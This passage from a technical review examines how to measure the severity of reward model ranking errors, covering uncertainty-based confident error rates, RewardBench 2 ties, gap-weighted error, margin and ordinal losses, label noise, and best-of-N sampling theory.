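This is an exceedance rate with a separate threshold for each pair. If $\beta$ is 2 and both uncertainties are 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so an error of 1 point counts. If both uncertainties are 0.3, the threshold rises to 1.2 and the same error does not count. Multiplying the scores and uncertainties by five leaves the rate unchanged, so it does not depend on the units of the scores.

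The confident false rate depends heavily on how the model estimates $u$. A common method trains an ensemble of small networks on top of the same language model, 20 of them in *RewardUQ*, and takes the standard deviation of their scores. Networks trained on the same pairs can make the same mistake, which makes $u$ small where it should be large. $u$ can also be too large, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. If one network scores all responses to a prompt 10 points higher than another does, both rank them identically, but the standard deviation is large, so the intervals overlap and the confident false rate falls even though the networks agree on the ranking. *RewardUQ* counters this with a training penalty that keeps every network's scores close to zero.

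The comparison tested four methods of estimating uncertainty on RewardBench, with base models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best. The base model's earlier training mattered most. Models built on an existing reward model made more rankings that were both confident and correct, and had a better balance between these and confident errors, than models built on a general-purpose language model. As models grew larger, confident correct rankings increased faster than confident errors decreased. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing gains from size to overconfidence in the larger models. Calibration error was mostly below 0.10, so it would have been little help in detecting this overconfidence.

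A model can reach a confident false rate of zero by making all its intervals very wide. *RewardUQ* therefore combines the rate with the share of confident correct rankings in a single score,

$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2\,F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2\,T},$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and wrong rankings, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of confident ones among them. This score can reward overconfidence. Take a model with 100 correct rankings, 40 of them confident, and 10 errors, 2 of them confident. It scores 0.33. If it shrank all its intervals to nothing, all 10 errors would become confident ones, and its score would rise to 0.65. For judging severity, it is better to report the two rates separately.

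### Measuring the gap against equally good answers

RewardBench 2 instead takes its unit from the score differences between equally correct answers. Its Ties section has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, so any difference between their scores is noise. The amount of noise shows how large a difference has to be to be meaningful.

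Malik and colleagues score this section on two conditions. The first is that every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. The other is that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones:

$$\underbrace{\min r(\text{correct}) - \max r(\text{incorrect})}_{\text{gap}} \;>\; \underbrace{\max r(\text{correct}) - \min r(\text{correct})}_{\text{spread}}.$$

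Suppose the correct answers score between 5 and 6. If the best incorrect answer scores 4.5, the order is right, but the gap of 0.5 is smaller than the spread of 1, so the model fails the second condition. If the best incorrect answer scores 3.5, the gap is 1.5 and the model passes. Multiplying all the scores by five changes neither result.

Models with similar overall scores can differ a lot on Ties. Among the reward models Malik and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B averaged 76.1 and 75.5 over the whole benchmark but scored 88.3 and 67.4 on Ties.

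The same idea could give error margins a unit, which is the gap between a model's scores for equally good answers. An error of 0.5 points is unremarkable in a model that scores such answers a full point apart, but serious in one that scores them within 0.05. RewardBench 2 does not report margins this way. Its second condition is pass or fail, so a model gets no extra penalty for a wrong answer that leads by 20 points. The approach also needs prompts with several answers known to be equally good, which are easy to write when asking for a color of the rainbow but hard to write for essays or medical advice.

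### Scores and margins from different prompts

All of these measures combine results from many prompts, but each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero point. This matters when filtering a dataset, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied in *Poolwise*. They pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and checked how human annotators had rated those responses.

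One experiment compared otherwise identical reward models trained with and without a target for each prompt's average score. At the larger of two model sizes, the model without the target ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. Another experiment used six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points.

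Error margins are safe from this particular problem. Both scores in a margin belong to the same prompt, so a constant $c(x)$ added to every score for that prompt cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+).$$

The spread used to normalize margins is reliable only if the evaluator computes it within each prompt, as in the formula above. A standard deviation over all scores in a test set would also include differences between prompts, so a reward model with large offsets between prompts would have a large spread, and its errors would look mild.

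Differences in scale between prompts do not cancel, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments do not cover them. If a model's scores for coding prompts are spread three times as widely as its scores for chat, an ordinary coding error will have a margin three times that of an ordinary chat error. The largest errors in the pooled list will then be mostly coding errors, even if the model handles code no worse than chat. The wider spread may be legitimate, since annotators agree more about whether code works than about which reply is friendlier, and stronger agreement should produce larger score differences. An evaluator can check whether it is legitimate by fitting the log-loss constant separately for each kind of prompt. If the constants are similar, the evaluator can reasonably pool the margins. If they differ widely, the evaluator needs to correct the margins for each kind separately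 before pooling them, or keep separate distributions.

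## How much worse was the response the model preferred?

The quality gap is how much worse the higher-scored response actually is. It can be large when the error margin is small, and vice versa. The table adds two errors to the earlier examples of the misspelled word and the painkiller dose.

| | Small quality gap | Large quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 0.1 | The slightly duller of two good birthday poems scores higher | An answer giving ten times the safe dose of a painkiller scores just above the accurate one |
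| Margin of 20 | An answer with a misspelled word scores far above the same answer without it | A script that deletes the user's files scores far above one that renames them as requested |

The margin correctly indicates that the poem error is mild and the script error is severe. But it makes the misspelling look as severe as the deleted files, and the overdose as mild as the duller poem. Rescaling or calibrating the scores can't fix this, because neither adds information about the responses. If a system returns the higher-scoring of two responses, an error makes the output worse by the full quality gap, whatever the margin.

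### Where the gap can come from

The most direct source is people's judgment of how much better one response is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people grade each pair of responses in the HelpSteer2 dataset from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They kept the three grades closest to each other, averaged them and rounded. A final grade of 0 means that annotators disagreed about which response was better. For example, grades of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0. They also dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest grades were more than 2 apart. Agreement on the raw grades was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after they removed outlying grades, widely disputed pairs and pairs with a final grade of 0.

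Grades are ordinal, so the step from 2 to 3 may be worth far more quality than the step from 0 to 1. The scale also has a ceiling, so a response can be graded "much better" whether the other one gives a wrong date or a lethal dose. Groups of annotators also use the scale differently. In the later HelpSteer3 dataset, grades from one vendor's annotators clustered around −2 and +2, while those from another vendor's clustered around 0 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or the second vendor's prompts may have been easier.

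Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked whether stronger grades in HelpSteer3 are more reliable. They held out one annotator's grade and looked at pairs where the remaining annotators agreed on which response was better. The held-out annotator agreed with them in 96.35% of cases when the others' grades were weak, and in 100% when they were stronger. The 100% probably follows from the filtering, because HelpSteer3 leaves out pairs whose three retained grades differ by more than 2. If two annotators average +2, the third can't have preferred the other response. As Khorasani and colleagues note, the check doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced.

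The gap between two responses can also be estimated by subtracting one's rating from the other's. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, as well as grading pairs. Subtraction works for any two rated responses to the same prompt, even if nobody compared them. The differences have a 0.90 correlation with the pair grades, although the same people gave both in one sitting. But a five-point scale is coarse. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Ratings are also noisy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of a single annotator's helpfulness rating at 0.62. People also use rating scales differently. Among the annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of aesthetic judgments, average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ratings at either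 end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%.

The cheapest way to estimate the gap in quality between two responses is to use a trusted scorer, a second reward model whose scores stand in for true reward. It can score any number of responses, but it makes ranking errors of its own. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a public reward model picked the response people preferred in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, while a proprietary one did so in 74% and 88%. These figures measure only how often the scorer gets the direction of the gap right. The size of the gap is in the scorer's own units, so it has the same problems of scale as error margins.

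A trusted scorer may also share the tested model's faults. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same collection of open data, which includes human judgments from HelpSteer2. On average, the models still favored vague and jargon-filled responses more than people did. If the tested model and the trusted scorer both overrate vague answers, the evaluator will not see the error.

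### Weighting errors by the gap

With a gap $g_i$ for every test pair, an evaluator can compute a gap-weighted error rate:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{errors}} g_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i}.$$

This measure is the share of the total quality gap across the test set's pairs that the model's errors would lose. The example below compares two models, C and D, on five pairs, with gaps based on human grades.

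| Pair | Gap | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | correct | error, margin 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | correct | correct |
| 3 | 2 | correct | correct |
| 4 | 1 | error, margin 4 | correct |
| 5 | 1 | error, margin 2 | correct |

Model D scores better than model C on both of the usual measures, with an error rate of 20% against 40% and a mean error margin of 0.1 against 3. But the gaps add up to 10 grades, of which model C loses 2 and model D loses 3, so $G$ is 20% for C and 30% for D. Dividing the losses by the number of pairs instead gives the average loss per pair, 0.4 grades for C and 0.6 for D.

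This result depends on the spacing of the grades. Model D is worse only if an error on a "much better" pair counts more than twice as much as one on a "slightly better" pair. If the three grades were worth 1, 1.2 and 1.4, $G$ would be 33% for model C and 23% for model D. An evaluator should therefore try several plausible spacings and check whether the models' order changes.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

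Reporting accuracy separately for each grade is simpler and requires no assumption about the spacing between grades. The best-known example is *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models. Meta's annotators labeled how strongly they preferred the chosen response in each pair, and Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The table gives the safety model's accuracy on safety test pairs and the helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness test pairs.

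| Annotators' label | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The overall figures differ by only 1.3 points, but on the pairs with the clearest differences, the helpfulness model was wrong more than three times as often (19.3% against 5.7%). If each label covered a quarter of the pairs and the labels were weighted 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gap-weighted error rates would be about 27% for the helpfulness model and 16% for the other.

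The breakdown also helps distinguish a change in the reward model's accuracy from a change in the mix of pairs. As Meta's chat models improved, a growing share of the pairs contained two nearly equal responses. That shift can lower overall accuracy even if the reward model remains just as accurate at every grade.

More recent breakdowns show a similar pattern for language models acting as judges. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that create 3D models, compared judges' scores with the majority view of three human reviewers. The best judge agreed with people on 83.0% of 147 pairs, but on only 68.6% of pairs whose average scores were less than 10 points apart. These percentages are consistent with 70 close pairs, which would put agreement on the other 77 at about 96%. This breakdown groups pairs by the gap between their scores rather than by how strongly people preferred one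 side. Ties may also explain part of the drop, because a judge matches a human tie only if its two scores are equal.

Low accuracy on close pairs is partly due to unreliable labels. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), human raters agreed with each other on 55% of the comparisons that were hardest for an AI judge and on 82% of those where it was most confident. An accuracy of 55% on "negligibly better" pairs may therefore be about what a second human rater would achieve. It is much harder to attribute the helpfulness model's 19.3% error rate on "significantly better" pairs to the labels.

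### Using the grades in training

Developers can also train a reward model on the grades. Write $s$ for the chosen response's lead, $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$. Three simple methods modify the Bradley-Terry loss with numbers that the developer picks:

$$\text{fixed margin: } -\log\sigma(s - m), \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(s),$$

$$\text{soft label: } -p\log\sigma(s) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-s).$$

Meta used the fixed-margin loss for Llama 2, with $m$ as high as 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced with the HelpSteer2 grades, has the same effect as repeating a pair $m$ times in the data. The soft-label loss treats a grade as the probability that the chosen response is better, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.75 for a slight one.

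The ordinal loss of Afsharrad and colleagues replaces these hand-picked numbers with thresholds learned from the data. If the interval for a grade runs from threshold $a$ to threshold $b$, the model gives that grade the probability

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s),$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade that annotators gave. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together. If a threshold is in a place that makes the observed grades improbable, the loss moves it. In the symmetric version, which usually worked best, each negative threshold mirrors a positive one.

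With thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and a lead of 1 point, the model gives a 24% chance of "slightly better", 26% of "better", 12% of "much better", 20% of a tie and 18% of a preference for the other response. The lead lies in the interval for "slightly better", but "better" is more probable because its interval is wider. Predicting the grade whose interval contains the lead can therefore give a different answer from predicting the most probable grade, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe the two methods as equivalent.

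The next table shows how much each loss falls per point of added lead, which measures how strongly training widens the lead. A negative number means that training narrows the lead.

| Loss | "Slightly better", trails by 1 | "Much better", trails by 1 | "Slightly better", leads by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Fixed margin ($m$ = 1, 3) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
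| Scaled ($m$ = 1, 3) | 0.73 | 2.19 | 0.00 |
| Soft label ($p$ = 0.75, 0.95) | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Ordinal (thresholds as above) | 0.74 | 0.98 | −1.00 |

The scaled loss adds by far the most extra weight to errors with a large quality gap. The fixed margin matters more for pairs the model already ranks correctly. When the preferred response in a "much better" pair leads by 2, the margin loss still has a gradient of magnitude 0.73, compared with 0.12 for the plain loss. Only the soft-label and ordinal losses penalize the model for exaggerating a slight preference, which limits the scale of the scores.

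None of these losses is consistently the most accurate. In Meta's test, the larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% and lowered it slightly on the closest pairs. They also pushed scores toward two extremes, so Meta recommended more work on calibration. Wang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter models scored 91.5% on RewardBench with both the plain and the fixed-margin loss, and 92.7% with the scaled one. The plain loss did best in the tests in *Skywork-Reward* (2024). The symmetric ordinal loss had the highest RewardBench average in three of Afsharrad and colleagues' six combinations of base model and dataset.

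Its main advantage is in predicting the grades themselves. On 448 pairs from HelpSteer2, 72.5% of its predictions were within one grade, compared with at most 48.7% for the models with thresholds fitted afterwards. Its predictions were off by 1.060 grades on average, while the lowest average error among the other three was 1.725 grades, from the soft-label model.

That comparison makes the ordinal model look better than it is, because the other three did worse than a constant guess. In HelpSteer2 as a whole, predicting a tie for every pair would be off by about 1.4 grades on average and within one grade 55% of the time. A likely reason for the three models' poor results is that Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds on the same pairs they had used to train the reward models. The fixed-margin model's average error was 0.994 grades on those pairs and 2.181 on the test pairs. Fitting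 the thresholds on held-out pairs would be a fairer test. The ordinal model beats the soft-label model by 38%, but it beats the constant guess by only about a quarter.

### Small gaps are the easiest to reverse

Meta's helpfulness and safety models both made more errors as the responses became more alike. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a simple reason. Let $g$ be the true gap between two responses and $s$ the reward model's estimate of it, in the same units. The model can reverse the order only if its estimate is off by more than the gap itself:

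$$|s - g| > g.$$

An estimate that is off by 1 point can reverse a gap of 0.5 but not one of 3. In a ranking error with margin $m$, the estimate is $-m$, so it is off by exactly $g + m$. This connects the two meanings of severity: for a given estimation error, a larger gap leaves less room for a margin. It also limits how common the worst errors can be. If the average squared estimation error is $\varepsilon^2$, then

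$$\text{share of pairs that are errors with } g + m \ge k \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{k^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, at most 4% of pairs can be errors whose gap and margin add up to 5 or more.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of score gaps with a small neural network that learned artificial scores for 16 items. In one version they kept the order of the items but spaced their scores evenly, so no two were very close. The network ranked pairs more accurately in this version, especially when it had few comparisons to learn from. The improvement was greatest for pairs with the smallest gaps.

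This is some reassurance that errors are more common where less is at stake. But the bound uses an average estimation error, and a model can be accurate on average while misjudging a rare kind of response by 20 points. The theory also defines the true gap as a difference in Bradley-Terry scores, so if many raters miss a dangerous medical error, the gap counts as small, and the theory predicts that reward models will often misrank the responses.

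### What if the label is wrong?

A large-margin error may be a correct ranking of a pair whose test label is reversed, and even a few reversed labels can account for most of the apparent severe errors. Suppose a test set has 3,000 pairs, 1% of the labels are reversed at random, and the model scores the better response more than 5 points higher on 60% of pairs. About 18 of the 30 mislabeled pairs would then be counted as errors of more than 5 points. If the model also made 9 real errors that large, two thirds of its apparent severe errors would be labeling mistakes.

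*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 30% of training pairs left one reward model's accuracy above 61% but steadily shrank its mean signed margin. A model trained on noisy labels can therefore have smaller error margins because all its margins are smaller. Errors in the strength of a preference seem to matter less than errors in its direction. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training grade up or down by one, their ordinal model averaged 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Replacing a quarter of the grades with random ones lowered the average to 80.4%. They did not measure how either kind of noise changed the error margins.

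There may also be no single right label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Most of the disagreements came from taste or unclear prompts. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a question on gold and silver necklaces deserved a 53-word or a 356-word answer. Reward models' scores barely reflected the disagreement. One model that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when they had strong opposing preferences.

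An evaluator can distinguish these cases by having people relabel the largest errors without seeing the original labels or the scores. The annotators should be allowed to call a tie, and should run code and check facts where they can. If nearly all of them choose the response that the original label favored, the reward model made a severe ranking error. If nearly all choose the other response, the label was wrong and the model was right. If they split, the model is still overconfident, because even a 60–40 split justifies a lead of only 0.4 points.

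The number of annotators matters because a small group can agree by chance. If people in general are evenly divided about a pair, three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time, five one time in 16, and ten one time in 512. Asking the same people again later helps separate stable differences in taste from indecision. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose the same side in a second session for 73.9% of their "much better" judgments, but for only 17 of 29 "slightly better" ones.

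A check on RewardBench suggests that its labels are mostly correct. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) sampled 50 of the pairs that its ten best models most often got wrong and had three people relabel each one. The majority agreed with the original label for 98% of the pairs. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong labels among such pairs could still be as high as about 10%. The paper also selected pairs by how many models got them wrong rather than by margin, so the largest errors of any one model need a separate check.

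Relabeling only the errors would bias the result in the model's favor, because corrections could only remove errors. The evaluator should therefore mix in correctly ranked pairs with equally large leads. If the label on one of those is backward, the model has made a severe error that the original test counted as a success.

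## Is a low error rate enough when the model picks the best of many samples?

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores. Two theoretical analyses reach different conclusions about how close it comes to the best possible method. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model by its squared distance from the true reward, and judges best-of-N by the average true reward of the responses it returns. It proves that best-of-N can fall well short of the best possible method. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures a reward model by its error rate on pairs, and judges best-of-N by how often its response beats an ordinary one. It proves that no method does better on this measure by more than a logarithmic factor.

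The two papers share an author, Adam Block, and their results are different but compatible. They differ because a single ranking error can reduce quality by almost any amount.

### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the base policy's responses to a prompt are ordinary, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The other 1 in 1,000 is a bad response, worse than any ordinary one, but the reward model gives it the top score. If an evaluator draws two responses, the reward model ranks them wrongly whenever exactly one is bad, which happens in 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%, of pairs.

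Best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it is among the N candidates, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which best-of-N's response is truly better than a fresh draw from the base policy, with ties counting half. The last two columns give best-of-N's average true reward when the bad response is slightly worse than the worst ordinary response (−0.1) and when it is disastrous (−100).

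| N | Returns the bad response | Win rate | Average reward, bad response worth −0.1 | Average reward, bad response worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 90.0% | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 89.6% | 0.89 | −8.6 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.30 | −62.9 |

The error rate and the win rate are the same for both versions. At N = 10, best-of-N beats the base policy 90% of the time, but if the bad response is disastrous, users are already worse off than with no selection. The win rate peaks at about 94% near N = 31 and then falls. A developer who tracked it would notice that 1,000 samples are too many, but could not tell from it whether the bad responses were dull or dangerous.

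The numbers in the table do not depend on the error margin, so they would be the same whether the bad response led by 0.1 points or by 20. A larger margin matters only if it moves a bad response above more of the other candidates, which cannot happen when the response already ranks first. The severity of an error in best-of-N is therefore its quality gap.

Where the errors occur in the ranking also matters. Suppose another reward model ranks the better half of all responses perfectly and puts the worse half below them in random order. It misranks 12.5% of pairs, over 60 times as many as the model above. But best-of-10 can pick the wrong response only if all ten candidates come from the worse half, which happens about once in 1,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues found a real case of a correct top choice on one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Among thousands of sampled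 answers, the reward model ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a correct one. With enough samples, best-of-N would always get that problem right, no matter how the model ranked the other answers.

### What each analysis guarantees

Both papers compare best-of-N on a single prompt with some better policy $\pi^*$, such as one that writes only excellent responses. Both also use the fact that best-of-N can only return a response it has drawn, so it makes any response at most N times as probable as it is under the base policy $\pi_0$.

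Huang and colleagues assume that scores and true rewards lie between 0 and a maximum $R$, and that the reward model's average squared error on the base policy's responses is small:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big].$$

Since best-of-N multiplies the probability of any response by at most N, the average squared error on the responses it returns is at most $N\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^2$. The scores of those responses therefore differ from their true rewards by at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^2}$ on average. This is the cost of drawing too many candidates. The cost of drawing too few depends on coverage, the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over responses from $\pi^*$, written $C$. If $\pi^*$ draws from the best 1% of the base policy's responses, $C$ is 100. Writing $J$ for expected true reward and $\lesssim$ for "at most, up to a constant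 factor", their main theorem for best-of-N is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{best-of-}N) \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon_{\text{sq}})}{N}}_{\text{too few candidates}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{N\,\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^2}}_{\text{too many}},$$

provided N is at least a constant times $C\log(R/\varepsilon_{\text{sq}})$.

With the best choice of N, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems no choice of N gives best-of-N a better rate. No method can guarantee a loss below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^2}$, but this limit shrinks faster, in proportion to $\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}$. If $\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}$ is 0.001, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001, so the loss from best-of-N could be about ten times larger than necessary. Best-of-N does reach the faster rate if no response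 is many times more probable under $\pi^*$ than under the base policy.

Sriraman and Block replace both the error and the outcome. Let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if $y$ scores higher than $y'$, 0 if it scores lower and ½ if they tie. The pairwise error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_0}\big|\phi_r(y,y') - \phi_{r^*}(y,y')\big|,$$

which is the error rate on pairs drawn from the base policy, with half an error for a tie in only one of the two rankings. The outcome is the win rate $W$ against the base policy. Their main theorem for best-of-N is

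$$W(\pi^*) - W(\text{best-of-}N) \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}_{\text{too many candidates}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)}_{\text{too few}}, \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_0)$ is the share of $\pi^*$'s probability that a policy cannot match if it makes no response more than M times as probable as the base policy does. They also prove that for any method that selects from the base policy's samples, there is a problem on which the loss is at least of order $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_0)$, with M chosen to minimize this sum. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this bound up to the logarithm. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) obtains a limit of the same general form, error times coverage, for methods that use pairwise preferences directly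 and don't need a single score for each response.

A low error rate is enough for best-of-N only if it is low compared with 1/N. The proof shows that the win rate according to the reward model can differ from the true win rate by at most $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is the error rate. With the example's error rate of 0.2%, this bound is 2 percentage points at N = 10 and 20 points at N = 100, about twice the chance of returning the bad response. At N = 1,000 the bound is 200 points, which guarantees nothing because two win rates can't differ by more than 100 points.

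### Why squared error and pairwise error are incomparable

Sriraman and Block show that a reward model's pairwise error can be small while its squared error is large, and vice versa. For example, if a model's scores are exactly five times the true rewards, it ranks every pair correctly and its pairwise error is zero, but its squared error may be huge. Best-of-N would still pick the sample with the highest true reward.

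For the other direction, they construct a problem in which a share $p$ of responses is excellent and the rest have nearly identical true rewards, between 0 and $\varepsilon/2$. The reward model adds or subtracts $\varepsilon$ at random from each true reward, so its squared error is $\varepsilon^2$, which can be arbitrarily small. But when it compares two of the near-identical responses, the noise has opposite signs half of the time. The noise then determines the order, which is wrong in half of those cases. The pairwise error is therefore at least $(1-p)^2/4$. With $p$ at 10%, that is about 20% of pairs, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Almost none of these errors matter, since each lowers the true reward by at most $\varepsilon/2$.

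Squared error distinguishes the two versions of the bad response, while pairwise error is 0.2% for both. If the model gives the bad response a score of 1 and scores every ordinary response exactly right, the squared error is 0.0012 when the bad response is worth −0.1 and 10.2 when it is worth −100.

But squared error also depends on the error margin, which does not affect best-of-N's choice. If the mildly bad response scored 20 instead of 1, the squared error would rise more than 300-fold, from 0.0012 to 0.40, but best-of-N would return the same responses. Pairwise error depends on neither the margin nor the quality gap.

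### A small pairwise error cannot limit the loss of true reward

Sriraman and Block state this limit of their own approach in Proposition 3. For any selection method, any $M \ge 2$, any $\varepsilon$ below $1/M$ and any shortfall, however large, there is a problem with pairwise error at most $\varepsilon$ and $\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_0) = \varepsilon M$ on which the method's expected true reward is lower than $\pi^*$'s by that amount.

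To build the problem, let the reward model give one top score to a set $S$ of responses, which has probability $1/M$ under the base policy, and a score of 0 to everything else. The scores give the method no way to distinguish the responses within $S$. Whatever it does, some subset $P$ of $S$ with base probability $\varepsilon$ receives at least its proportional share, $\varepsilon M$, of the method's choices from $S$. Now let the responses in $P$ be worthless, like those outside $S$, and let the rest of $S$ have true reward $v$. A policy $\pi^*$ that draws only from the valuable part of $S$ earns $v$, so

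$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{method}) \ge v\,\varepsilon M, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

The pairwise error is this small because the two rankings disagree only when exactly one of the two responses is in $P$. Each of those pairs counts as half an error, because one ranking has a tie and the other doesn't. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the reward model has a pairwise error of 0.1%, and the method loses at least a tenth of $v$. Raising $v$ from 1 to 1,000 raises the minimum loss from 0.1 to 100 without changing the pairwise error.

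The proof lets $v$ grow without limit. Bounding the rewards caps the loss, but a reward model with a tiny error rate can still eliminate nearly all of the possible gain. Suppose one response in 200 solves a hard problem and has a true reward of 1. Wrong answers have true rewards between 0 and 0.01, depending on how well they are presented. The reward model's only mistake is to rank the best-presented wrong answers, another one in 200, above the correct ones, so it misranks one pair in 20,000. With a perfect ranking, best-of-1,000 would return a correct answer 99.3% of the time. With this reward model, it does so 0.7% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.99 to about 0.02. The win rate falls only from 99.7% to 99.4%, because a well-presented wrong answer still beats nearly everything the base policy writes.

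The conflict disappears if true reward has only two values, such as correct and incorrect. The quality gap is then the same whenever the reward model misranks a correct and an incorrect answer, and each extra percentage point of accuracy adds half a point to the win rate. Sriraman and Block note that their theorem recovers the earlier result in this case.

### Which outcome should count?

The first argument for win rate is that people compare responses, while nobody observes a true reward. Sriraman and Block therefore call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct". Many language model evaluations, including the AlpacaEval benchmark, report win rates. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that evaluators can estimate a win rate without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, as long as their preference data covers the relevant pairs.

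In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) require an evaluation to rise with the probability that people prefer a response, and to weight prompts, responses and the responses they are compared with by how often they occur. They prove that every such evaluation is a win rate, possibly with the preference probabilities transformed by an increasing function. Average reward is one such evaluation if the Bradley-Terry model holds, with log odds as the function. But a Bradley-Terry reward reflects how reliably people choose a response, not how much harm a bad one does.

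Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue for counting the size of each improvement. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units to the developer, and a second improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the first is clearly the better choice. They prove that no algorithm that learns only which response is better can always find the model the developer would most prefer. Differences between users add to the problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that if each user provides one comparison, every method loses some average utility in the worst case, even with unlimited data, because populations with very different welfare can produce identical comparisons (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026).

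Whitfill and Slocum also tried to measure cardinal rewards, in response to the complaint that they are artificial. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, they asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Labelers reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing between the two. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage may come from units, since the choice data contained no information about the payment scale. The payments were also hypothetical, and they would not reflect errors that labelers fail to notice, such as a medical error.

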